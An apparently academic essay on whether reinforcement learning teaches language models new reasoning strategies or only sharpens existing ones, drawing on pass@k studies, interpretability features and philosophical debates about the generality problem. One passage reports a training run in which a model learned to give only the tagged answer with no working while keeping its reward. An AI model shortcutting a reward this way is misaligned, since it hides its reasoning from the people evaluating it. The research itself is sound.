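The exploratory results in *OMEGA* also varied by task family. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on the two lowest levels of each family. On logic-grid puzzles, where accuracy started at 30%, RL raised it by 61 percentage points at the trained levels and by 53 points at the next level up. In geometry the gains were 31 and 8 points. For greatest common divisor problems, accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3% even when training covered levels 1 to 4.

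Accuracy on transformative problems mostly stayed near 0%. It rose by 10 points on one set, but the model still used the familiar method and solved only the variants simple enough for it. On matrix rank problems, RL lowered transformative accuracy by 30 points from the base model's 70%. Training on the ordinary version seems to have strengthened a method that suited the changed version less well.

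### A hundred new problems or one new family?

In the HAS result, the base model solved none of the test puzzles and the RL model solved nearly all of them. These numbers are so unusually clear that the rule for combining results into a verdict on the family hardly matters, but the verdict still changes with the size of the unit of description.

| What the judge counts | Base model | RL model | Verdict |
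|---|---|---|---|
| Single test cases | Passes some; rate not reported | Passes all of them on nearly every puzzle | More reliable, not shown to be new |
| The 100 HAS test puzzles | None solved in 128 attempts each | Nearly all solved | About 100 new problems |
| The HAS family | No member solved | Nearly all members solved | One new family |
| All pattern-matching puzzles, HAS and REGEX together | Solves some REGEX puzzles | Also solves HAS | Not new under the any-member rule |

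"About 100 new problems" is correct but exaggerates the evidence, since one general repair to the model's programs could account for them all. "One new family" avoids this exaggeration, but it depends on treating HAS as separate from REGEX, on which Sun and colleagues report that the base model's success rate was small but above zero.

The base model must have passed some individual test cases, because the first stage could make progress only if some programs passed more test cases than others. Sun and colleagues do not report how many it passed on average.

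Partial credit can mean very little, though. If half of the test tapes lack the required pattern, a factory that rejects every robot would pass half of the test cases without looking at the tape. To find out whether the base model had part of the ability, a judge should compare the model's score with the scores of such trivial factories, and separately check the tapes that a correct factory must accept.

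In a printed failed attempt at the BRRR puzzle, the base model planned a machine that keeps track of how much of the pattern it has seen, which is the right general idea. But its machine rejects the robot at the first symbol that does not fit, so it could accept only tapes that begin with BRRR. The program also omits the keyword that the notation requires for each puller. The RL model's correct program follows the same plan, but after a mismatch it returns to an earlier stage and continues searching. On this puzzle, at least, training seems to have corrected the execution of a plan the base model could already produce.

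### Do the failures survive more samples?

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) made the best-known claim of this kind before DELTA with ProRL, an unusually long RL run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They reported tasks on which the base model failed no matter how many answers they sampled, while the RL model always succeeded. Several of these tasks came from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzle generators.

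*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) retested ProRL with up to 16,384 samples per puzzle, concentrating on families that ProRL's developers had described as hard for the base model. In nine of the 15 families it plots, the base model caught up with the RL model and both eventually solved every puzzle. On a hard form of graph colouring, for instance, the RL model was right in 96% of single attempts and the base model in 12%, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts.

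In three families, the RL model still led at the largest number of attempts plotted: puzzles about transforming a row of cells, a box-moving task, and graph colouring with 20 vertices, judging by the name. The base model overtook it in the other three. In counting animals' legs, for example, the RL model scored 28% to the base model's 4% with a single attempt, but 30% to the base model's 40% with 1,024.

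The original claim therefore holds for some families and fails for others. Graph colouring falls into both groups, so even "ProRL learned graph colouring" is incomplete without the size of the graphs. Yang's results for a later version, ProRL v2, show that token limits can also complicate such comparisons.

*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) gives clearer support for new families. In its maze tests, a base model that takes images as input solved none of the harder mazes, those with at least five steps and two turns, in up to 512 attempts. After RL, the model solved about 10% of mazes with two turns. The paper concludes that no amount of sampling could have recovered a solution from the base model. This conclusion is too strong, because 512 failures on one maze are consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.6%, although failures on many mazes together would reduce the upper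 limit on the average success rate.

### What invented families say about ordinary tasks

These results may have little bearing on training models on ordinary mathematics or code. Pretraining data includes huge amounts of mathematics and Python but nothing written in Manufactoria's notation, so an invented family may leave unusually large room for RL to add something. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples, and the models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers. With enough samples, the models still solved complex problems on ordinary benchmarks, whereas 128 samples never produced a full pass on HAS.

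Wu and colleagues' numbers fit this reply. Problems that the base model had not solved made up 3.6% of ProRL v2's successes outside mathematics, but only 0.7% in mathematics. In both areas, ProRL v2 lost more problems than it gained.

Problems in an invented family also tend to share one method, so a single discovery can make all of them solvable, whereas the hardest problems on an ordinary benchmark may each need a different method. The staged training also relied on partial credit, which test cases can easily provide for programs. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that grading the intermediate steps of a mathematical solution takes a lot of resources. Prakash and Buvanesh, whose graph problems need almost no outside knowledge, leave open whether their remedy works for mathematics or programming.

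These points limit what the experiments can predict, but HAS is still strong evidence against the general claim that RL can never take a model beyond what its base model produces in a realistic number of samples. The bouncing-ball programs are also ordinary Python, although RL in that case started from a model that could already solve some scenes.

DELTA includes material for a more direct test. Its reported RL results all come from Manufactoria and bouncing balls, but it also has families of database queries, formal proofs and competitive-programming problems, with about 500 programming problems for each of five algorithms. Applying the same five steps to the competitive-programming families would show whether RL can teach the base model to solve a family it previously could not, in a language it already knows well. The judge would first need to find an algorithm for which the base model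 fails every problem.

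## Judging by the strategy the solutions use

A model that starts solving a family of problems may have learned a new method or may be carrying out an old one more accurately. Both models followed the same plan in the Manufactoria puzzle about BRRR, but this became clear only from reading the programs.

Comparing strategies requires a rule for deciding when two solutions use the same one. Suppose three solutions add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The first pairs 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, and computes 50 × 101. The second puts 100 into the formula n(n + 1)/2 and computes 100 × 101 ÷ 2. The third uses the same pairing as the first but is written in French. Researchers have compared strategies in four ways, each with a different rule.

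| Method | Two solutions share a strategy if | Verdict on the three sums |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the solutions | a reader finds the same key steps in both | The two pairings match; readers may disagree about the formula |
| Probability under the base model | the base model gives both a similar probability | The French solution may look new |
| Structure of the final expression | the calculations have the same shape | The pairing and the formula differ |
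| Features inside the model | the same internal features are active | Depends on whether the features follow the method or the language |

### Reading the solutions

To compare strategies directly, a judge reads a correct solution from the RL model beside a failed one from the base model and identifies the steps that appear in only one of them. The judge then looks for each of those steps in other samples from the model whose solution lacked it. Yang did this for physics problems and a smaller number of mathematics problems, using the language model Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge.

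At first the readers knew which model had written each solution and which solution was correct. Readers who expect the RL model to contribute something new may look harder for it, so Yang repeated the comparison on 143 pairs with the labels removed. The readers reported a step found only in the RL model's solution in 80 pairs, and a step found only in the base model's failed solution in 71. Comparing the two counts shows that most of the apparent novelty is ordinary variation between two attempts at a problem, which a count of only the RL model's additions would have missed.

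Yang then checked the claims in 50 randomly chosen pairs, again without knowing which model had written what, and upheld fewer than half of the claims that could be decided.

| | Steps only in the RL model's solution | Steps only in the base model's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with such a step, according to the blind readers | 80 of 143 | 71 of 143 |
| Claims the human check upheld | 10 of 26 | 9 of 19 |
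| Physics steps that turned up in four other samples from the other model | 49 of 60 | 52 of 62 |

Of the ten RL steps that the human check upheld, nine appeared in the base model's other samples. With only ten steps, the true share could be as low as about 56%. The reverse search matters more than the exact figure, because the RL model's samples contain the base model's steps about as often. If training had added many new steps, the base model's samples should have lacked more of the RL model's steps.

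The search may count too many steps as found, though. No human checked the steps it found, and a reader who is told to look for a step may accept something vaguely similar. Yang did check the physics steps that the search did not find, and upheld two of the 11 from the RL models and four of the 10 from the base models.

A step can also appear in a model's samples without the model using it correctly. Across physics and mathematics, a search of the base models' samples for 71 of the RL models' steps found 58, or about four fifths. The base models had used 32 of these correctly before abandoning them, and had only mentioned the other 26 or used them wrongly. If two solutions share a strategy only when both carry out its main step correctly, the base models had less than half of the 71 steps.

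Yang found the same failure to follow through on problems the base model could sometimes solve. A separate check covered 40 problems that the base model got right in one to four of eight attempts and the RL model got right more often. On 12, the two solutions differed only in the form of the answer or in the grading, and on two more, the step the reader named turned out not to matter. The base model also wrote the decisive step for each of the remaining 26.

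The decisive steps appeared in the base model's correct answers, as expected, but also in its wrong answers to all 26 problems. On 17 of these problems, the wrong answers stated the step without carrying it through. On the other nine, they used it correctly and failed elsewhere. This suggests that RL made the models more likely to complete solutions they had started. Yang allows that committing to the right approach is itself a skill, but it is not a new way of solving the problem.

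Checking one step at a time can also miss new combinations of steps. A base model could write every step of a strategy somewhere in its samples but never put them together in one solution. Someone searching for each step separately would find them all and conclude that nothing was new. In the experiments on string functions, tests of single operations similarly missed the failures to combine them. To detect a new combination, a reader has to look for the whole sequence in a single base-model sample.

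### Counting only sound reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) change the pass@k calculation to count a sample as a success only if both its reasoning and its final answer are correct. They use a language model to check the reasoning, and they call the measure CoT-Pass@K, after "chain of thought", the usual name for the working a model writes before its answer.

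Judging solutions by their strategy can greatly change how two models compare. Suppose a base model and an RL model each answer a problem correctly in 1% of samples, but the reasoning is sound in one tenth of the base model's correct answers and nine tenths of the RL model's.

| Chance of at least one success in 256 samples | Base model | RL model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 92% | 92% |
| Correct answer and sound reasoning | 23% | 90% |

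Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with DAPO, an RL model trained from it. DAPO is one of the models that the base model overtook on AIME 2024 when Yue and colleagues counted only answers. When Wen and colleagues counted the reasoning too, the RL model stayed ahead on AIME problems at every k. They conclude that RLVR does encourage correct reasoning, and that lucky answers had hidden this.

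The hand check by Yue and colleagues suggests the opposite, since it found valid solutions to most of the problems the base model rarely solved. Hand-checking is more trustworthy than a language model's grading, but it covered very few AIME problems. The studies also measured slightly different things. One valid solution among many samples shows that the base model can reason its way to the answer, while the curves of Wen and colleagues also depend on how rare such solutions are.

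The grader's mistakes matter more as k, the number of samples per problem, grows. Suppose the base model reaches the right answer by bad reasoning in 10% of its samples, and the grader wrongly approves 2% of those. The chance of a false success is 0.2% per sample, but the chance of at least one in 1,024 samples is about 87%. The judge should therefore read the approved samples on every problem that has only one or two of them. A grader that is too strict causes the opposite error, by rejecting the only sound solution over a small slip.

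Even with perfect grading, the measure would not show whether a strategy is new. It is best understood as a count of solved problems that excludes guesses. It treats all sound solutions alike, so it does not distinguish an RL model that uses the base model's method more carefully from one that has switched to another method.

### The probability of a solution under the base model

A judge can also take a solution written by the RL model and calculate how likely the base model was to write the same text. No reader or grader is needed. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of T tokens, where the base model gives token t the probability pₜ after all the tokens before it,

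perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ ln pₜ).

A low perplexity means that the base model gives the tokens in the text high probabilities on average. The perplexity is 1 if every token gets a probability of 1, and 2 if every token gets 0.5.

Yue and colleagues measured the base model's perplexity on responses to two AIME 2024 problems, using 16 responses from each of the base and RL models. The RL model's responses had low perplexities, similar to those of the base model's own more predictable responses. They concluded that the RL model's reasoning paths were already in the base model's distribution. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, which proposed MaxRL, reports a similar test on 15 solutions to three problems, and its result suggests the opposite.

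Neither test covers enough problems to support a general conclusion, and the choice of problems could explain the difference. The AIME 2024 lists of Yue and colleagues contain no problem that only the RL model solved, so they cannot show what happens on such problems. A useful test would start with problems that, after resampling, only the RL model solves, and compare them with problems that both models solve.

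A larger test would still face a problem with perplexity itself, which is an average over all the tokens. Most tokens in a solution copy numbers, complete familiar phrases or do routine algebra, while a few decide the approach. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens. The base model gives ten decisive tokens a probability of 0.001 each and the other 990 a probability of 0.9. The calculation is

- ten decisive tokens: 10 × −ln 0.001 = 69.1
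- 990 routine tokens: 990 × −ln 0.9 = 104.3
- perplexity: exp(173.4 / 1,000) = 1.19

If all 1,000 tokens had a probability of 0.9, the perplexity would be 1.11. This is close to the first text's perplexity, and a graph of many responses might not separate the two. But the chance of choosing all ten decisive tokens is 0.001^10, or 10^−30, so the base model would practically never write the first text. Top-p sampling at 0.95 would usually rule it out completely.

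Perplexity can also make an old strategy look new. Suppose training changes the layout of a solution but not its method, so that 300 of the 1,000 tokens are headings, symbols and line breaks, each with a probability of 0.3. If the other tokens stay at 0.9, the perplexity is 1.54, compared with 1.19 for the solution with the ten unlikely decisions. A judge who relied on perplexity would mistake the reformatted solution for the one with the new strategy.

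Using the probability of the whole text would not solve this, because any particular long answer is extremely unlikely, including the base model's own. A 1,000-token text in which every token has a probability of 0.9 has a total probability of about 10^−46. The test should instead use the combined probability of all the texts that use the strategy. If the base model had 100 equally good wordings at each decisive point in the example, each with a probability of 0.001, it would take the right direction there 10% of the time. Its chance of doing so at all ten points would be 10^−10, which is still tiny but 10^20 times larger than its chance of producing one exact wording at every point.

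The individual token probabilities are more informative than their average because they show where the RL model's solution departs most from what the base model would write. A judge can have the base model generate many continuations from just before each of these points, then read them. If many reach the same idea in other words, the base model already had that part of the strategy. This is close to Qu's test with partial solutions, but here the probabilities show where to cut the solution.

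### The shape of the solution

In some tasks, a program can sort solutions by structure without a person reading them. Park and colleagues did this with the number game Countdown, where an answer is an arithmetic expression. They turned each expression into a tree, with the operations at the branching points and the numbers at the ends. They then replaced the numbers with letters, so that 9 ÷ 3 + 1 became A ÷ B + C.

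Different expressions can describe the same calculation, so the program merges them by fixed rules. It removes unnecessary brackets, rewrites A − (B − C) as A − B + C, and puts the larger part first where the order makes no difference. This leaves 18 patterns for three numbers and 96 for four. Two solutions share a strategy if they reduce to the same pattern. Other researchers can apply this rule and get the same result, which is hard to guarantee when readers judge the solutions. Park and colleagues also report that their main findings hold under other merging rules.

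They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters with GRPO on puzzles with three or four numbers. In one experiment, they removed every training puzzle built from A ÷ B + C or its four-number extensions, such as A ÷ B + C + D and A ÷ (B + C) + D. After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model still used the missing patterns correctly, producing the three-number pattern first and the four-number extensions later.

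The base models could already write all of these patterns, so nothing was new judged by pattern alone. But they very rarely used one on a puzzle that called for it, even when Park and colleagues gave them 512 times the training budget. Park and colleagues conclude that the base models lacked the skill of matching patterns to puzzles, or had it only very weakly, and that the RL model learned it.

The base models' other results support this account. They tended to write one guess after another until they ran out of tokens, and they solved three-number puzzles in 2%, 5% and 10% of attempts, depending on model size. These rates are not far from what random guessing would achieve. Three numbers allow at most 108 different expressions, so ten random guesses have roughly a 10% chance of including a given one. The base models were thus much like the guessing model in case A. After training, all three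 models were right almost every time.

What the RL model learned is less certain, because the tree describes the final expression and not the search that led to it. The numbers 4, 3, 2 and 2 make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. A model might find this by noticing that 16 − 4 = 12, which it can build from the remaining numbers, or by trying dozens of expressions in a fixed order. Both methods produce the same tree, so a model that had learned only to search more systematically would also start using the missing patterns in the right places. Counting the expressions the model tries before the correct one would help show which it learned, since a model that recognizes when a pattern fits should need only a few attempts.

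Training may also have rewarded the missing patterns by accident, because many puzzles have several solutions. For example, 6, 3 and 2 can make 4 as 6 × 2 ÷ 3 or as 6 ÷ 3 + 2. If the training set contained this puzzle as an example of the first pattern, a model that answered with the second would still have earned the reward. Removing a pattern completely requires checking every remaining puzzle for solutions that use it.

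Park and colleagues are more cautious elsewhere in the paper. They describe their results as compatible both with models discovering new reasoning and with models sharpening old reasoning. They say they are studying how models learn to combine skills, not trying to decide between these two explanations.

Their measurements do show that a strategy can appear long before it becomes reliable. They call a pattern present if the model writes it at least once across the test set, and reliable if at least 80% of the answers that use it are correct. On five-number puzzles, which were absent from training, most patterns were soon present, but the share that were reliable stayed much lower. A judge who requires only that a strategy appear will therefore call it learned much earlier than one who also requires it to be reliable.

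An average over all expression shapes would hide that some were harder than others. In A ÷ (B − C ÷ D), the model has to commit to dividing A before it has worked out what goes in the brackets. Among the four-number expressions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote with division as the main operation, 61% were correct when the longer part was on the right, 77% when it was on the left, and 88% when each side had two numbers. The gap between left and right was much smaller in the largest model, at 83% and 80%.

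Few tasks have solutions with such a clear structure, but formal proofs come close because some steps split a proof into exactly two parts. Park and colleagues compared the proofs written by Goedel-Prover-V2, a 32-billion-parameter RL model, with the worked examples used to train it before RL. Proofs with more of the work in the second part made up 35% of the examples and 29% of the model's proofs of the same statements. Balanced proofs rose from 51% to 56%. Every type of split was common in both sets, so this looks like a change in how often the model uses each one. The comparison is indirect because the developers did not release the pre-RL model, whose own proofs may have differed from the examples.

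### Features inside the model

All the methods so far depend on the text a model writes, but Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, look inside the model. At each token, every layer of a language model holds a list of numbers that later layers use. In their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, each list has 1,536 numbers, and no single number has a clear meaning. So they used a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rebuilds each list from only 32 entries, called features, in a dictionary of 12,288. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the tokens where it is most active.

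Du and colleagues trained a single dictionary on the base model and all the RL checkpoints together, because features from separate dictionaries would not correspond. This let them follow each feature through 600 steps of GRPO. Only about ten features changed substantially, and the changes were largest near the model's output. The features that grew stronger were active on arithmetic symbols, the marks that open and close formulas, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps. Features for connecting phrases and for the objects and units in a problem grew weaker.

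To test whether the stronger features cause the improvement in scores, Du and colleagues added them to the base model's internal state. They scored the answers by strict accuracy, which requires the correct answer inside the tags that the training rewarded, and by lenient accuracy, which ignores the tags.

| | Base model | Base model with features added | RL model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict accuracy | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
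| Lenient accuracy | 27.5% | 33.3% | 30.8% |
| Answers with the required tags | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

Adding the features reproduced the whole gain in strict accuracy, which is good evidence that most of that gain was formatting. It provides little evidence about reasoning, which had hardly improved in this RL model. Its lenient accuracy was only about three points above the base model's, well within the margin of error. When Du and colleagues continued training for another 2,000 steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Formatting had changed much earlier, and about 86% of the features' total strengthening happened within the first 50 steps. Someone who examined only an early checkpoint would therefore have concluded that RL taught the model only formatting.

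Du and colleagues also looked for features involved in the reasoning itself. They chose features that were active in the base model's rare correct answers, distinguished hard mathematics questions from trivial ones, grew stronger across four mathematics benchmarks, and were prominent late in the model's answers. They then ran two tests.

*Ablation* removes the features from the RL model. Lenient accuracy fell from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH-500. Results on general knowledge and logic questions barely changed, so the features seem to matter mainly for arithmetic. Removing a set of formatting features instead changed lenient accuracy by less than one point, and removing random sets of the same size made almost no difference. The size of the effect is less clear, because the same paper also reports drops of 30 to 37 points on GSM8K without explaining the difference.

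*Injection* adds the features to the base model. Simply adding them did not reproduce the effect of RL. Holding them at a fixed strength worked better, but the best setting raised accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from RL. Du and colleagues observed that these features stay active while the RL model writes its answer but gradually fade in the base model. They suggest that the reasoning depends on a process the model has to sustain, which a constant addition cannot replace.

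The ablation result shows that the RL model depends on these features, but not that RL created them. The method only selected features that were active in the base model's correct answers, so it could not have selected a feature that the base model lacked. Du and colleagues describe an artificial benchmark for testing whether RL can create new features, but they report no results from it.

The dictionary also leaves about half of the variation in the model's internal state unexplained, and a new strategy could lie in that half. The main measurements of change come from the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, so they can miss changes that arise only while it writes its solution.

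Even a complete dictionary of features would not settle whether two solutions that share features also share a strategy. Trying small numbers and completing the square both involve multiplication and addition, so both may activate the same arithmetic features. They differ in the order of the operations and the reason for each, which a list of active features does not record. For now, features are better at showing that a gain is only formatting than at showing that two pieces of reasoning follow the same method.

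Du and colleagues used another model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, to test directly whether the base model could already solve the problems that RL had fixed. They found 29 GSM8K problems that the RL model got right and the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29. But it needed few attempts for most of them, since it was right in 23.5% of single samples and solved 78% of the problems within eight. The test also checked only the answers, so the base model may have used different strategies from the RL model.

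Worked examples in the prompt can also test for elicitation, because they change what the model writes without changing its weights. On GSM8K, they raised a base model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the 76.0% that the RL model reached without them, so most of what RL added there was already available to the base model. On MATH-500, which is harder, they raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, only about a third of the way to the RL model's 61.4%, so they don't account for most of the gain from RL.

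In one of Du and colleagues' training runs, the model learned to give only the tagged answer, with no working, so readers could not judge its strategy on the training problems. Its answers to those problems shrank from 205 tokens to nine, while the reward stayed high. On unfamiliar problems, the same model still wrote solutions of normal length, and its arithmetic features remained stable. Problems from outside the training set are therefore better for comparing strategies, because the model still shows its working on them.

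## Drawing the boundaries and reporting the verdict

A benchmark separates its problems from one another, but nothing marks the boundaries between skills, task families or strategies. The HAS puzzles count as a new family when grouped on their own but not when grouped with the REGEX puzzles, and both groupings follow a sensible rule. Whoever judges a training run therefore has to draw the boundaries, and a careless choice can decide the verdict before either model is tested.

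### Units that are too narrow or too wide

Suppose a judge counts every distinct equation as a separate capability. The judge would then credit an RL model trained on a thousand quadratics with a new capability for each further quadratic that it solves and the base model misses. The number of new capabilities would keep growing as the judge wrote more quadratics, even though one method solves them all.

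The opposite mistake is to choose a unit as broad as "programming". The base model could already write some working programs, so under the any-member rule no programming result could count as new. Using an average score instead would hide almost as much. If the 100 HAS test puzzles were part of a benchmark of 10,000 programming problems, going from solving none of the puzzles to solving all of them would raise the score by one percentage point.

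Both mistakes are familiar from a philosophical debate about knowledge. In *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, Dutant and Olsson (2013) call them the single case problem, where a description is so narrow that it fits only one event, and the no distinction problem, where a description is so broad that it covers things that plainly deserve different verdicts.

### The generality problem

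Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that mostly leads to true beliefs. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) give the example of Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree nearby. The process in Smith's eyes and brain happened once, so it has no success rate of its own. Only a repeatable type of process has one, and this process belongs to many types. It is a case of seeing, of recognizing a tree by the shape of its leaves, and of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window). Some of these types are very reliable and others are very unreliable. Conee and Feldman argue that until reliabilists say which type matters, the theory can't be used to judge whether Smith's belief, or any other, is justified.

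An RL model may solve a problem that the base model did not. Calling that single result a new capability requires specifying the type of task it represents, and the verdict may depend on whether that type is "this equation", "quadratics with whole-number solutions" or "algebra".

Statistics has a closely related problem, called the reference class problem. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) illustrate it with Alfred, who attended a rodeo. Of everyone there, 99% had not paid, compared with 10% of the former Boy Scouts and about a third of the Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout there, so nobody has data on people exactly like him, and the three larger groups give different probabilities that he did not pay.

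The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this problem affects most informative accounts of probability, not only those that define it by frequencies. He answers that a probability always depends on a condition. The probability that Alfred has not paid is different given that he was a Boy Scout than given that he is Canadian, and there is no probability apart from such conditions. Hájek concedes that this leaves open which condition someone should rely on when they have to act.

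Likewise, a training result is new or not new relative to a unit, a test and a budget. This makes the difficulty less damaging here than it is for reliabilism. A reliabilist wants to say that Smith's belief is simply justified, so the theory needs one relevant type. Someone judging a training run can say without contradiction that the result is new for one unit and not for another, but still has to decide which units to report.

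### Which of the philosophers' replies carry over

Conee and Feldman require any solution to follow a general principle, and they explain why with a horse race. Someone might claim that "the suitable type" of horse always wins, and then, after each race, name the features that made the winner suitable. The claim has no content, because it would fit any winner. A judge who groups problems into families after seeing which ones the RL model solved makes the same mistake.

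James Beebe's statistical proposal, which Dutant and Olsson examine, is the most useful one to adapt. Beebe first keeps only the types whose members solve the same information-processing problem, with the same algorithm, on the same cognitive architecture. He then picks the broadest of these that is homogeneous, meaning that dividing it further would not produce subtypes with different success rates. This test divides vision by lighting, which affects how often people see correctly, but not by the day of the week, which has no effect.

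Applied to tasks, this rule would split the quadratics in the earlier example into those with whole-number solutions, which the base model could solve, and the rest, which it mostly could not.

Dutant and Olsson show that Beebe's rule either picks out no definite type or reduces reliability to truth. The second outcome could arise because any group containing both successes and failures can be split into the two, which changes the success rate. If the rule allows that split, the only homogeneous groups left are those with a success rate of 0% or 100%. On a benchmark, the corresponding "family" is the set of problems that only the RL model solved, which is new by construction. A judge can avoid this by dividing problems only by features listed in advance and visible in the problem itself, such as the required algorithm or the size of the input. The groups then depend on the list, so the list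 belongs in the report.

Another reply appeals to everyday categories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, Erik Olsson builds on a finding that people largely agree on how to name things. In one experiment, at least 530 of 540 answers used the same middle-level word for an object, such as "dog" rather than "animal" or "labrador". Olsson suggests that people classify ways of forming beliefs with similar agreement. Such agreement helps in naming units, since readers will understand "geometry" or "sorting" without a definition. But it does not settle where a unit's boundaries lie, because a model's successes need not follow the categories that people find natural.

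Michael Bishop argues that a version of the generality problem affects every plausible theory of justification, not only reliabilism. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, denies that Bishop's examples show this. Something like Bishop's point holds for training runs, because a researcher who reports that RL added nothing new has also chosen a unit of description and should explain that choice, just as a researcher who reports a gain should. But having the same obligation does not help either researcher choose a unit.

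Alvin Goldman replies that people judge reliability well without naming a type. Someone who watches a friend sink more than 80% of her basketball shots can conclude that her way of shooting is reliable without being able to describe it. Similarly, a judge can say that an RL model has become more reliable on a benchmark without deciding which skills are involved. To call a capability new, the judge must also say what the base model lacked.

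Dutant and Olsson mention in a footnote that a solution need not find a single type for each belief. Several types would be enough if they were all reliable or all unreliable. The debate's most practical lesson for grouping tasks is that nobody has to settle which grouping is correct if the verdict is the same under every reasonable one.

### Drawing boundaries by purpose

A judge can start from the decision that depends on the verdict. A company that wants a model to write database queries needs a verdict on the queries its staff will ask for, so it can sample queries from its own records and treat those as the family. A developer choosing between more RL and more worked examples needs separate verdicts on the steps and on whole solutions, as in Qu's protocol.

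Conee and Feldman discuss a similar idea, that the context of a conversation determines the relevant type, and accept that it sometimes does. For example, a driver might list three ways of starting an old car, only two of which usually work, then start the car and remark that the process was reliable. Listeners know which of the three types the driver means. But Conee and Feldman object that ordinary talk about knowledge rarely comes with such a list. Someone reporting on a training run can supply one by naming the units they considered and the decision those units serve.

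Their best objection is harder to answer. Smith glimpses a bird in poor light and names its species. Jones, watching, thinks nobody could know this from such a glimpse, but Smith recognized the bird by its song. The type that interested Jones had nothing to do with how Smith knew. A company's purposes can also pick out a type that doesn't match how the model works. "Handling invoices" may combine tasks that the model does by unrelated methods, such as reading dates, adding columns of figures and spotting duplicates. The family is still the right one for the company's decision, but success on some of its tasks is poor evidence about the others, so the judge has to sample every part of it.

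### Drawing boundaries by data

A second approach groups tasks if their results rise and fall together across models, training runs or checkpoints, or if practice on one improves the other. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' text games are an unusually clear case, because most runs learned the new response for either all nine obstacle-tool pairs or none of them.

Eric Michaud and colleagues made an earlier attempt to find such groups automatically when they proposed the quantization model of scaling in 2023. In this model, a network learns discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, roughly in order of how often they are useful, and its smooth improvement with size is the sum of many small jumps. To look for these pieces, they grouped tokens of text that a language model would predict better after similar changes to its weights.

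The most serious objection is circularity. Suppose a judge trains a model on task A and finds that tasks B and C improve but D does not. The judge then defines a family containing A, B and C, and reports that learning spread through the whole family. No result could have contradicted this, because the judge would have left out any task that failed to improve.

The remedy is to use different evidence for defining the groups and for testing the new run. The judge can define the groups from earlier runs, preferably on other base models, and fix them before testing whether a new run improves the whole group. Park and colleagues avoided the circularity differently, by defining related patterns from the form of the arithmetic before they removed any from training.

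Tasks can also improve together for reasons that have little to do with a shared ability. If training teaches a model to put its answers in the required tags, scores rise on every task, and all the tasks appear to belong to one family. Tasks of similar difficulty may also improve at the same time. Sun and colleagues sort their 14 Manufactoria families into four levels by the average scores of four language models. This is a sensible ranking of difficulty, but tasks of similar difficulty are not necessarily related. When they tested two preparatory families at a similar level, only one helped with HAS.

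Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. Practice on long division may improve subtraction, while practice on subtraction does little for long division. A family is supposed to contain both skills or neither, so the judge has to choose a rule, such as requiring improvement in both directions, and decide how large an improvement must be to count.

Roth and Tolbert offer a way to test two competing groupings against each other. They consider two prediction models that fit the data equally well overall but often disagree about individuals. Their method collects the cases where one model predicts a clearly higher probability than the other and checks the outcomes. If one predicts 70% on average in those cases and the other 30%, at least one of them must be wrong by 20 percentage points or more, whatever the true rate is. Correcting that error makes the model more accurate,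 and repeating the process soon leaves little disagreement.

For tasks, the two predictions could come from grouping problems in two ways, such as by topic and by proof method. Suppose the RL model solves 70% of geometry problems but 30% of problems that require a proof by cases. To decide which rate better predicts performance on geometry problems that require a proof by cases, a judge can test the model on a fresh batch of them. If it solves 35%, proof method was the better predictor for these problems.

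The method needs more data than most reasoning benchmarks provide. Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 data points would be enough to make two fairly accurate models agree to within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases, while most of these benchmarks have a few hundred problems. The method also corrects predictions without choosing a unit. After correction, two groupings could give the same prediction for every problem and still divide the problems into different families. Nor does the method solve the original problem of the single case, so a judge cannot use it to decide what one newly solved problem represents.

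### Drawing boundaries by mechanism

The third approach is to count two tasks as the same if the model performs the same internal computation for both. This comes closest to what people usually mean by a capability, and it would separate real skills from groups of tasks that merely improve together.

Conee and Feldman's objection to psychological types applies here with little change. They compare a belief to a pot of water boiling at sea level. The event can be described as water boiling at sea-level pressure, as water boiling, or as a liquid boiling. All three descriptions are accurate, and physics gives no reason to prefer one. Likewise, the computation that factors x² + 6x − 7 can be described as finding two numbers with a given sum and product, as factoring, or as doing algebra. Looking inside the model may show which parts are active without showing how broadly to describe what they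 do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jack Lyons's 2019 attempt to fix the width. Lyons takes the complete algorithm behind a belief together with every factor that affects how it runs, such as lighting and attention. The answer is definite but, as Lyons notes, very fine-grained. For a language model, the factors might include the size of the numbers, the length of the prompt and the wording of the question, so the judge would again have close to one family per problem.

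Training can also change the mechanism that defines the groups. In the quadratics example, equations with and without whole-number solutions are two kinds of task for the base model but one kind for the RL model, which completes the square for both. Neither grouping is more correct. A judge who groups tasks by mechanism should report the grouping for each model, because the change from two groups to one may be the most important effect of the training.

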